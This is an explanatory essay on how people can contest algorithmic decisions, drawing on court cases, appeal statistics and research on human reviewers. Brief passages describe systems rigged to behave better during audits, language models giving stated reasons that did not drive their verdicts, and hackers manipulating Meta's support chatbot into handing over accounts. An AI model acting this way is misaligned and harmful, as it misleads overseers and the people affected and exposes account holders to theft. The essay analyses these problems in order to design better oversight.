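Between 2011 and 2015 the city's school district rated teachers partly by a score from a private company, SAS. The company's software compared growth in the test results of a teacher's pupils with the state average. Dividing the score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, gave an index that determined which of five ratings the teacher received, so a teacher at −1.99 got a better rating than one at −2.01. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

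The district gave teachers an overview of the method, a guide to reading their reports, and a list of the pupils linked to them, but teachers could not recalculate their scores from this information. SAS kept its software secret even from the district, which did not check the scores itself. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores despite having far more access than any teacher. To correct a mistake, the district would have had to pay to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might have changed other teachers' scores.

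The teachers' union sued. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith, in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), applied an older rule that a teacher facing dismissal must learn the reason in enough detail to show any error. He compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court had held that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute for a chance to test the samples, and Smith thought the same was true of a description of the scoring method.

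This was a pretrial ruling, not a final judgment. Smith let the claim that the procedure was unfair proceed, but dismissed the claims that the scores were irrational and too vague. The teachers could therefore keep arguing that they must be able to check the arithmetic, but they could not use the Constitution to demand a better measure of good teaching.

### Five ways a challenge can fail

Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that laws and researchers have focused on explanations and neglected evidence. Stewart divides the obstacles to a challenge into five types, which the table applies to Marta.

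| Failure | In Marta's case | Stewart's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | The agency gives no reason | A duty to explain |
| Explanation without evidence | The agency gives a reason that she cannot check | A right to evidence |
| Evidence without a forum | She has the evidence, but nobody has to hear her appeal | A compulsory route of appeal |
| A forum without standards | A reviewer hears her but can decide on any basis | Published standards and precedents |
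| Standards without remedies | The reviewer agrees with her, but the agency still does not pay | A duty to correct the decision |

To support the case for a right to evidence, Stewart collected 168 legal disputes about algorithms from 19 countries, dating from 2012 to 2025. In the finished cases, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system won or got a substantial settlement in 101 of 109 (93%). Those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11 (9%). The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Among people with evidence, the success rate was 94% both for those who received a detailed explanation and for those who received none. The four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost.

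These figures cannot show that evidence causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and people with strong cases may find it easier to obtain documents. Stewart also coded every case alone. Borderline cases were coded as having partial access to evidence if the plaintiffs could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as having none if their claims stayed general. People with good cases tend to make specific claims, so the category partly measures how good the case was. Only 11 cases without evidence had finished, and two of Stewart's tables give slightly different totals for the losses.

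Evidence also does not help when the law protects the defendant. In six American cases against online platforms, the plaintiffs had examined the algorithms in full but lost because Section 230, a federal statute, shields platforms from many claims about content that users post.

Stewart's argument is stronger for disputes over scores than for disputes over how a rule was read, where a full and honest explanation supplies most of the evidence. A Houston teacher could not dispute a score without the data behind it, but once the agency has admitted that it applied a notice requirement, Marta can dispute that requirement with little more than the text of the rule.

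### "Had your income been higher"

For a statistical model, researchers often recommend a counterfactual explanation, such as "had your income been €5,000 higher, you would have got the loan". Software usually finds one by searching for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would reverse the result. The explanation is easy to understand, and the lender does not have to reveal how the model works. It also suits applicants who accept the refusal and want to qualify next time. Huang and Grote ask whether it helps someone who thinks the refusal was wrong.

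Knowing what would have changed a decision can sometimes help an appellant challenge it. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, an employer would have hired Kenji if he had been white and everything else had stayed the same. That is evidence of discrimination, and they argue that he should be able to use it even if an extra year of experience would also have got him the job. A counterfactual can also expose bad data. Suppose Aisha's bank refuses her a mortgage and tells her that she would have qualified with debt payments below 40% of her income. If she knows that hers are 30%, the bank has an old figure or has calculated it wrongly.

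Many counterfactuals are true at once, and the deployer usually chooses which to disclose. Kenji's employer could truthfully tell him that an extra year of experience would have changed the decision, without mentioning that a different race would have changed it too. Aisha's bank could tell her that a larger deposit would have been enough, and she would never discover the mistake in her record. Huang and Grote think it would be simpler for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is right.

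Disclosing every relevant counterfactual becomes impractical as the number of characteristics grows, because they have to be tested in combination. Changing only an applicant's race or only their sex might make no difference, while changing both reverses the decision. With *n* characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, which is 3 for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

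Even the right counterfactual may not be enough to win an appeal. Employers turned down Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, for service jobs after he did badly on personality tests. A counterfactual could show that he would have been interviewed if he had done better on the tests. He would still have to show that his condition had lowered his results and that it was irrelevant to the work. Reports from earlier jobs could support the second claim.

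Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, are more pessimistic. Suppose a lender rejects Ana, who earns €2,990 a month, but would have accepted her at €3,000. If €10 should make no difference, one of those results must be wrong, but it could be the acceptance. Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that even when an applicant's intuition is correct, a counterfactual only shows an error somewhere near the applicant's case.

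They reach similar conclusions about two other popular methods. LIME estimates whether each piece of data pushed the score up or down in cases like the applicant's, and Anchors looks for a set of facts that nearly always leads to the same decision. Most models make errors somewhere, so an error in a similar case is weak evidence about Ana's.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify reversing a decision, while Huang and Grote ask only what would justify reviewing one. Freiesleben and colleagues also set aside discrimination, where counterfactuals are most useful. An error near Ana's case could be a reason to review her file, but it would not show that she should have the loan.

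### Evidence that could reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should, by a decision maker's own standards, persuade it to change its decision: incorrect data, facts that the system did not consider, and disagreement among equally good models.

Incorrect data is the most straightforward ground for appeal. If the bank's model approves Aisha once someone enters the right figure, the bank can defend its refusal only by casting doubt on its own model. New facts can be just as persuasive. A student whose work has been flagged by cheating-detection software can produce handwritten notes, early drafts and the document's version history. Marta's discharge letter is the same kind of evidence.

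Disagreement among models needs more explanation. Developers could usually have trained many different models that fit the data about equally well, because some of their choices, such as the random seed, are arbitrary. Suppose that 30 out of 100 such models would approve Ana's loan and 70 would reject it. If she should get the loan, 70 models are wrong about her, and if she should not, 30 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of misjudging her. In general, the chance of error is at least

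min(share of models that approve, share of models that reject).

A split like this is a good reason to review Ana's case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest. The 30% is the minimum chance of error before anyone knows which model the lender picked. Once the lender's model has rejected her, the split cannot show whether that rejection was a mistake, because if she is a bad risk, the 30 models that would have approved her are wrong.

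The framework also assumes that the system predicts a hidden fact, such as whether Ana will repay. But no hidden fact determines whether an emergency admission is a "good reason" for being away. To overturn the agency's reading, Marta would argue from the rule's wording and purpose, official guidance and earlier decisions.

### Letting people test the system

Huang and Grote would let people put their own what-if questions to the system instead of having the deployer choose the counterfactuals, and so would Stewart. Under Stewart's proposal, a person could ask for access within 30 days of an adverse decision and submit up to 50 variations. In one example, a hiring program gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. This result meets a trigger standard, so she can appeal and the employer has to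 justify the difference, but it does not by itself get her the job.

People also have to know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows everything about her own habits but not which of them matter to a doctor. They suggest caseworkers to help, which would make the scheme more expensive. They would also limit the number of questions, because people could use many answers to copy the model or infer private information about others. A dishonest deployer might program the system to behave better during tests, so Stewart proposes unannounced audits.

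### When a language model gives the reasons

A language model can write Marta a fluent explanation that does not describe what produced the refusal. If the model gives its verdict before its reasons, the reasons cannot have influenced the verdict. If it gives its reasons first, they can influence the verdict but may omit other influences, such as a phrase in the agency's instructions or the claimant's name.

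A reviewer can test a stated reason by changing the fact it depends on. In Marta's case, they could add a message dated 1 March telling the agency she will be away, then run the claim again. If the model still rejects the claim, the lack of notice did not decide the case. If it pays, notice made a difference, although something else in the file may also have mattered. The reviewer could also leave out the message and change "other" to "family". If the model then pays, it was responding to the category on the form, and its explanation was misleading.

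Marta can challenge the stated reason either way, because it is the one the agency gave her. The greater danger is that an acceptable reason hides a forbidden one, such as her nationality, because she would have no cause to look for it.

### Running the case again

Running the same file again may also produce a different answer. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. A deployer can set the software to always choose the most probable word, but tiny numerical differences between runs can still change the text, and the developer may have replaced the model since the first run.

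Suppose the model would refuse Marta's claim in 70% of runs. Two runs would then disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A favourable second run would show that chance played a part in the refusal, which should be enough for a person to review the claim. It should not settle the case, because if the agency gave every such claimant three runs and paid when the model approved the claim in any of them, 66% would get the money (1 − 0.7³), many of them because of luck.

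An unchanged second result is not very reassuring. If the model would pay in 5% of runs, there is still a 36% chance that 20 runs would all end in refusal (0.95²⁰). Under Stewart's limit of 50 variations, someone who needed ten runs for each version of a file could test only five versions.

Even with the randomness removed, the format of the question can still affect the answer, as it did in the insurance disputes Purushothama and colleagues studied. The extent of these problems will depend on the model, the instructions and the cases, so a deployer should measure them on its own system. It could run a sample of real files repeatedly and test the stated reasons, as in Marta's case.

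For a reviewer to repeat a decision, the deployer would need to have kept:

- the facts exactly as the model received them, with any documents that the system looked up;
- the full instructions, including the text of the rule;
- the model version, its settings and any random seed;
- the model's complete output, before other software shortened it or converted it into a decision;
- whatever happened next, such as the use of a threshold or a change by an official.

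These records are not enough if the developer has withdrawn the model, so the deployer also needs a copy of it or a contract that keeps the old version available. Stewart would require organisations to run tests on the version that made the decision and to keep logs for three years. An organisation that had lost the evidence would bear the burden of proof. When an exact repeat is impossible, an appellant can still use the log to prove that the model never received a particular fact, such as Marta's hospital stay.

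### Trade secrets

Some of what an appellant needs may belong to a company that wants to keep it secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good. The Austrian court that handled her case saw clear signs that this was untrue. Dun & Bradstreet maintained that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

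An expert advising the Austrian court thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges that led to each value. To let her check this information, the company would also have had to give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The EU court did not adopt the expert's list of disclosures. It held that people are entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, so that they can contest the decision. A complex formula alone is not enough. The EU court added that the Austrian judges could find it sufficient to tell CK how much different data would have changed the result. This kind of counterfactual explanation would let Dun & Bradstreet choose the examples unless the judges specified them.

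The Court of Justice of the European Union was firmer about secrecy, ruling that a company must give any information it considers secret to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally refused access whenever disclosure would reveal a business secret. CK therefore gets an independent check, though a judge who reads the material without her may overlook a mistake she would have recognised.

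Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to test a system with different data and to learn how much equally good models disagree about their case. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* supports a right to see one's data and receive an honest explanation, but the Court did not decide whether people can also demand such tests or information about disagreement between models.

In Houston, Smith would have let SAS keep its algorithm secret but stopped the district from using the scores. He wrote that if a public agency makes important employment decisions with a secret algorithm that prevents a fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the policy. The case later settled, and according to the American Federation of Teachers, a national union, the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on these scores in Houston because the district had no contractor willing or able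 to meet the court's standard. Smith's reasoning applies only to public bodies, whereas CK could use the GDPR against a private company.

Secrecy is harder to justify in a case like Marta's. She needs only the sentence in the agency's instructions on how the model should interpret "good reason", or confirmation that there isn't one. She doesn't need the model's code, and an agency can hardly claim that the meaning of a public rule is a trade secret.

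## Who reviews the decision, and whether the review is real

Marta has her discharge letter and a good argument about what "good reason" means, so she asks the agency to review her claim. Her request might go to the model that produced the refusal, a different model, or a member of staff. If that fails, she may be able to go to a dispute body or a court. These reviewers have different information and powers, and a reviewer who can correct the agency may not do so.

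### Five possible reviewers

| Reviewer | What it works from | What it can change | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same system, run again | The original file and anything the appellant adds | The result, if the deployer allows it | Almost nothing; seconds |
| A different model or a panel of models | The same file, with or without the first decision | The result, sometimes through a different reading of the rule | Very little; seconds or minutes |
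| A member of the deployer's staff | The file, new evidence and internal guidance | The decision, but seldom the guidance | Minutes or hours of work; days or weeks of waiting |
| An independent dispute body | Whatever the two sides submit | Depends on its powers; some can only recommend | Often free to the appellant; usually months |
| A tribunal or court | Evidence and legal argument, including documents it orders the deployer to produce | The decision, and often the reading of the rule for later cases | Fees and perhaps a lawyer; months or years |

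Running the same model again with the discharge letter would at least add the hospital stay to its input. But the model could again treat an absence without notice as having no good reason, because the rule and the model's instructions haven't changed. A different model might not invent this notice requirement, but it could invent another one that isn't in the rule.

A staff member could call the hospital, or see that the form has nowhere to enter an emergency admission. But staff usually work from a manual, and if it requires notice, a conscientious employee will refuse Marta just as reliably as the model did. She would then need someone who is free to disagree with the manual, often someone outside the agency.

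Deployers often arrange these reviewers in stages, with the cheapest first. This is sensible if the early stages correct many mistakes, but otherwise their main effect is to make people give up. If 1,000 people appeal, the first three stages correct nothing, and half of those refused give up after each stage, only 125 will reach the fourth.

### Human involvement and human intervention

Many laws provide for a human reviewer, and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has tried to specify what that person must do. Its draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Human involvement happens while the deployer is making a decision, and if it is meaningful, the special safeguards do not apply. Human intervention is one of those safeguards, and happens after a solely automated decision,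 when the decision subject asks for a person to review it.

A manager who samples 50 refusals every Friday is therefore not providing human intervention, even if she examines them carefully, because none of the claimants asked for it. The regulator also expects the reviewer to have the authority to change the result, to understand the system's limitations, and to consider both the original data and anything the person adds. The deployer should record how the reviewer reached a conclusion. It normally has one month to respond, and can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several requests.

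This guidance is not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and the regulator's list of work in progress, ICO's *Technology*, gave winter 2026 as the publication date. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the regulator's functions on 30 September. Its report on online advertising, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November. The regulator must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account, but it will probably not take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

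Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's local authorities, traces the test for human involvement to European guidelines, under which a person's involvement must be more than "a token gesture" and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The report also describes an Austrian ruling in which a court looked at how an organisation worked in practice. Factors that counted against calling its decisions solely automated included training advisers to make independent assessments, routinely checking the results, keeping records and discussing outcomes with the people concerned.

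Shoosmiths point out that the UK's 2025 reform removed much of the incentive to involve a person before a decision is made. Organisations can now save money by moving staff from making the original decisions to reviewing them. Reviewers will then have to catch mistakes that an official might once have prevented, and they will do so only for people who ask for a review.

Colorado's rule that a reviewer may not default to the system's output addresses the right problem but is difficult to enforce. Frequent agreement with the system does not show whether anyone examined the files, as with lenders that follow nearly every low credit score. Training, authority and access to the file are easier to verify, but a reviewer can have all three and still approve whatever the system recommends.

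### Complaints and outside bodies under the Digital Services Act

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except the smallest, to let users complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months after a decision to remove a post, suspend an account or stop payments for content. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. In every case, it must send the person a reasoned answer and tell them about outside remedies.

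Platforms may not decide these complaints by automated means alone. They must decide them "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff". A platform could argue that it complies when software drafts every answer and a team leader monitors the process. The British draft is stricter because it expects someone to review the individual case.

Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified for its impartiality and expertise. The user chooses the body and pays nothing or a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for a very complex dispute. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user does not have to pay the platform's costs unless they acted in manifest bad faith.

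Article 21 requires the platform to engage with the dispute body in good faith, but its main weakness is that the body's decision isn't binding. Users can still go to court if the platform ignores a decision in their favour, or without using the dispute body at all. The main strength of Article 21 is that users can have their appeal read by someone who doesn't work for the company that made the decision, without needing a lawyer.

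### Do people correct machines?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made without a human, some stressed that officials could depart from the software's advice, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that all of these depend on people being able to oversee algorithms well, which they mostly cannot do. In the research he reviewed, people struggled to judge how accurate an algorithm was and when to override it, and their overrides often made decisions worse.

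Green thought policies requiring human oversight could do harm as well as fail to help. An agency can adopt a questionable system because a human will supervise it, then blame that human when something goes wrong. He would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

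Experiments since then have mostly supported his pessimism about unaided human judgment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with or without simulated AI recommendations. Participants who saw no recommendations, or unbiased ones, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases when the bias was most severe. Being free to reject any recommendation therefore gave little protection against biased ones.

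Training does not reliably solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had recently completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. One group's advice was correct throughout, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with bad advice, the doctors did about 28 points worse on those. The sample was small and the patients were fictional.

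Experience partly protects reviewers from following wrong suggestions. In an earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists classified about 20% of scans correctly and the most experienced about 46%. Both groups classified roughly 80% correctly when the suggestion was right. Since wrong suggestions made even the most experienced radiologists much less accurate, a deployer cannot rely on seniority alone.

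The Dutch evidence is more encouraging, at least about machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud, which may have made them wary. The result also suggests that replacing the software with a human official would not stop reviewers from deferring, because they can defer to a colleague as easily as to a machine.

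None of these experiments reproduced an appeal. Someone reviewing Marta's claim knows that she disputes the result, and has her discharge letter and her argument about the rule. That should make an error easier to notice than in a stream of ordinary cases where the doubtful ones aren't marked. But a reviewer who has handled 40 weak appeals that morning may expect hers to be weak too. Experiments on people who handle appeals would be much more informative than further tests of whether people follow advice.

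### Designing a review that catches errors

One promising change is to hide the machine's answer until the reviewer has formed a view. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think before relying on an AI, with 199 participants. These techniques reduced acceptance of bad advice more than explanations did. Participants liked them least, and those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most.

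Hiding the software's answer until reviewers have formed their own can also lead to mistakes. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to interpret X-rays. Those who committed to a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the findings afterwards, whether they were right or wrong. When the software is usually right, some of this added disagreement will be mistaken. This matters less on appeal, where the point is to get a separate opinion.

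The agency can't completely hide the result from Marta's reviewer, because an appeal only follows a refusal and her letter quotes the reason for it. But it could ask the reviewer to read the rule, Marta's dates and the discharge letter, and write down a provisional decision before opening the model's explanation and her reply to it. The reviewer would then be less likely to begin by asking whether Marta gave notice.

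Requiring written reasons can help, but it can also discourage reviewers from making corrections. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions. Requiring some participants to correct each suggestion they marked as wrong reduced their engagement and made them more likely to accept incorrect suggestions. An agency creates the same incentive if it requires a page of reasons to overturn a refusal but only a click to uphold it. It should ask for reasons either way, and they should answer the appellant's main point, because a general statement such as "I have reviewed the file and agree with the decision" could be pasted into every letter.

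Beck and colleagues also found that participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did, and that sceptics detected more errors. A deployer can compare reviewers' results and have a second person check cases from those who almost never disagree with the machine. This is better than hiring only sceptics, since a person who distrusts every output will also reject correct ones.

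Whether reviewers have enough time is simpler to check. Suppose an agency receives 2,000 appeals a month and has two reviewers, each with 120 hours for casework. That allows 7.2 minutes per appeal to read the file, the rule and the new evidence and write an answer. This may be enough to correct a mistyped date, but not to settle a dispute about what a rule means. *Human review*, an audit checklist from the ICO, the British regulator, calls for a manageable caseload and adequate time, as well as reviewers who are independent and able to influence senior decisions.

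The same checklist includes logging every override and the reasons for it. The log is more useful if organisations can compare it with something else, such as a random sample of refused cases that experienced staff have decided again without seeing the model's answer. If staff disagree with the model in 8% of that sample but reviewers change only 1% of the refusals that people appeal, the reviewers are probably too deferential to the model, because appellants probably have better cases than average.

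An agency can also test its reviewers by mixing in files with known errors. The checklist suggests a similar test, which it calls mystery shopping. If a reviewer catches only 12 of 20 planted errors, the test has revealed a weakness that a list of qualifications would not. The planted files should include misreadings of the rule as well as wrong dates, because a reviewer who is excellent at finding typing errors may still accept a misreading of the notice requirement every time.

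### Closed accounts at Meta

Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts on 24 September 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026). She said she could not reach a person at Meta, which owns both platforms, and that its chatbots could not solve the problem.

The notice told her that she had broken the rules but not which rule or how. According to TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’*, she appealed, and within minutes Meta told her that her case was closed and she could not appeal again. She then created another account and paid US$14.99 for a month of Meta Verified, a subscription with extra support, hoping to reach a person. She got another chatbot, which ended the conversation because she had used up her support requests. According to *Meta a supprimé tous ses comptes Facebook et Instagram*,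 a French article on her case, Meta's page mentions contact from a human agent only for the US$149.99 and US$499.99 monthly plans.

Nobody outside Meta knows why it closed Ault's accounts. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal*, on the blog SmarterArticles (2026), recounts that she suspects a hacker because she found suspicious login attempts from shortly before the closure. If she is right, a reviewer could have settled the matter by checking the login records. She had no way to know that hacking was the issue to raise, and her exchanges with the chatbots did not cover it.

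According to SmarterArticles, Meta did not directly answer The Canadian Press' questions and referred the news agency to a post about its support tools. In a March 2026 statement quoted in Global News' *Meta says hackers can no longer access accounts through its AI chatbot*, Meta said it expected AI to take over work such as "repetitive reviews of graphic content" but promised that it would "still have people who review content". That leaves open whether a person reviews appeals against account closures.

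The New York Times had described similar cases in July. Camille Hanson and her husband, who taught English to nearly a million followers, lost their appeal after a week without learning which post had caused the problem, Notebookcheck reported. Meta says that humans handle such decisions. It also said that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised, and that AI was reducing enforcement mistakes, according to The Next Web (2026). Even if this is right, it concerns the original bans, not the quality of the appeals. The Canadian Press noted that Meta restored some of the accounts after the newspaper asked about them, so the company could correct those decisions when someone influential brought them to its attention.

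In Brazil, Meta's software treated three job advertisements on a local newspaper's Facebook page as fraud and suspended the page, which had 45,000 followers. The newspaper's managers said they had checked the vacancies with the employers, according to LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine*. No reviewer, human or machine, could have confirmed this from the text of the posts alone, but a person could have done so with a few telephone calls.

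These stories do not show how often Meta makes such mistakes, since reporters seldom write about accounts that a company was right to close. A rejection within minutes makes a careful review unlikely, but it does not prove that no human saw the appeal. In the EU, Ault could have asked for a reasoned answer under Article 20 and taken the dispute to an outside body without paying for a premium plan, but neither right covers a user in Toronto.

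Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that the company set up and funds, hears cases from around the world, but very few. It selected one account ban on 20 January 2026 and published its decision 135 days later, on 4 June, according to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026). The board can examine an important question at length, but it cannot review the case of everyone who loses an account.

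### The case for machine review

A company that makes millions of decisions a week can't have a panel of experts review every objection. A model can respond to objections at any hour and in many languages, and people who find forms difficult can explain the problem in conversation. Review by a model costs so little that a deployer could offer it to everyone it refuses, including people who would never have written a letter. If Marta could upload her discharge letter on a Saturday evening and have the allowance back by Sunday, she would probably not mind that no human had read it.

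The saving is worth much less if the second model makes the same mistakes as the original one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would match a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A deployer that chooses the best model from a rival developer may therefore get a less independent review than it expects.

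Suppose an agency has refused 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and a second model, which is correct in 90% of cases, reviews the refusals. If its mistakes are independent of the original model's, it will catch 90 of the wrong refusals and miss 10. Now suppose that half of the wrong refusals come from a misreading that both models share. The second model will miss all 50 of those and catch 45 of the other 50, so it will miss 55 in total. Those 55 people will go without money they are owed, and each will have a letter stating that a separate review confirmed the decision.

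In both versions, the second model wrongly disagrees with 90 of the 900 correct refusals, so its disagreement is a useful reason to send a file to a person, but not to pay automatically. It is also a poor reason to end an appeal that both models agree, because the files they agree on include those of everyone wrongly refused through their shared misreading.

A cautious deployer could let the machine approve appeals but never reject them, and pass the rest to staff. Marta would get her money quickly if the model accepted the discharge letter, and would lose nothing if it did not. The agency would overpay some people, so it would have to measure the error rate and perhaps limit automatic approvals to small amounts.

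That design is more dangerous for social media accounts, where a mistaken approval can harm someone else. In 2026 hackers asked Meta's support chatbot to link other people's accounts to new email addresses, then used the codes it sent to reset the passwords. The Next Web reported that 34,000 Instagram accounts were affected. Meta says it has fixed the problem. A chatbot can help someone like Ault only if it has the power to restore accounts, but a thief can exploit that power, so the platform has to verify who is asking before a chatbot or an employee hands the account back.

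## How often appeals succeed, and what that shows

Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 claims, and 10,000 of those refusals are wrong. Of the people refused, 1,000 appeal, including 800 who were wrongly refused, and the reviewers decide every appeal correctly. The agency therefore reverses 80% of the decisions appealed, although its error rate across all refusals is 10%. The other 9,200 people who were wrongly refused still don't have their money.

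The true error rate is not close to either the 80% success rate on appeal or the 0.8% of refusals that the agency had to correct (800 of 100,000). A journalist could cite the first figure to argue that the system is usually wrong, and the agency could cite the second in reply.

### From a reversal rate to an error rate

The missing information is how often the agency was wrong about people who did not appeal. If *a* is the share of refusals that people appeal, *r* is the reversal rate and *u* is the error rate among the unappealed refusals, then

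error rate = (a × r) + ((1 − a) × u).

In the example, *a* is 1%, *r* is 80% and *u* is 9,200 ÷ 99,000, or about 9.3%. An agency that records its appeals knows *a* and *r*, but these barely narrow the possible error rate when few people appeal. Without *u*, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.8%, if every unappealed refusal was right, to 99.8%, if every one was wrong.

The agency can estimate *u* by asking experienced staff to recheck a random sample of unappealed refusals without seeing the first result. In a sample of 1,000, they should find about 93 errors. The agency could then estimate, with 95% confidence, that between about 7,400 and 11,000 wrong refusals remain. The sample has to be random because files that staff pick as suspicious would be as unrepresentative as the appeals.

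The formula also counts every reversal as a corrected error. In practice, reviewers uphold some wrong decisions, and they reverse some that were reasonable on the original file because the appellant has sent a new document. Marta's discharge letter, for example, would be new to the agency, although its decision to refuse her was also wrong for another reason. Someone checking a sample of decisions should therefore record separately whether each one was right on the file and whether the person was entitled to the money.

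### Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the coverage and often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. The health policy organisation KFF analysed the insurers' reports to the government in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). KFF found that insurers decided 52.8 million requests that year and wholly or partly refused 4.1 million (7.7%). Patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 of the refusals (11.5%), and insurers wholly or partly reversed about 380,000 of those they appealed (80.7%).

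The successful appeals therefore amount to 9.3% of all refusals. The error rate would be 9.3% if every unappealed refusal was right and 97.8% if every one was wrong. KFF also point out that a reversal may only mean that the first request lacked the necessary documents, though the patient still had to wait.

Success rates vary widely between services. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12% of requests to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term care after a hospital stay. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of these refusals and won 95% of the appeals, according to *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. Half of the requests went through one contractor, naviHealth, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals that were appealed. Appeals succeeded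 less often for rehabilitation hospitals (43%) and long-term care hospitals (36%), according to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*.

KFF's figures give only mixed support to the idea that when very few people appeal, those who do have the strongest cases.

| Refusals | Period | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all insurers | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
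| Medicare Advantage, Kaiser only | 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% |
| Traditional Medicare, all services | Fiscal year 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, medical equipment | Fiscal year 2022 | 1.5% | 63.9% |
| Traditional Medicare, ambulance transport | Fiscal year 2022 | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Traditional Medicare, hospital outpatient services | Fiscal year 2022 | 6.6% | 22.2% |

Appeals over medical equipment were rare and usually succeeded, as expected under the assumption. But Kaiser had the lowest share of appeals and the lowest success rate of the large Medicare Advantage insurers. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and contracts with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may settle disagreements before the insurer refuses coverage, or be less willing to challenge the insurer. The appeal statistics cannot distinguish these explanations.

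### Does the software refuse anyone?

The published figures on Medicare Advantage refusals do not separate requests that software assessed from the rest, so the number of automated refusals is unknown. Insurers say that a clinician makes the final decision, so AI does not issue refusals. Critics say that AI selects the cases that face refusal.

Both can be right. Suppose software receives 1,000 requests, approves 850 at once and sends the other 150 to clinicians, who refuse 80. The software has refused nobody, but it has determined which 150 requests could be refused, since it approved the rest however weak they were. If it tends to send clinicians the requests of patients with a particular condition, those patients will get most of the refusals, even if the clinicians treat every file the same way.

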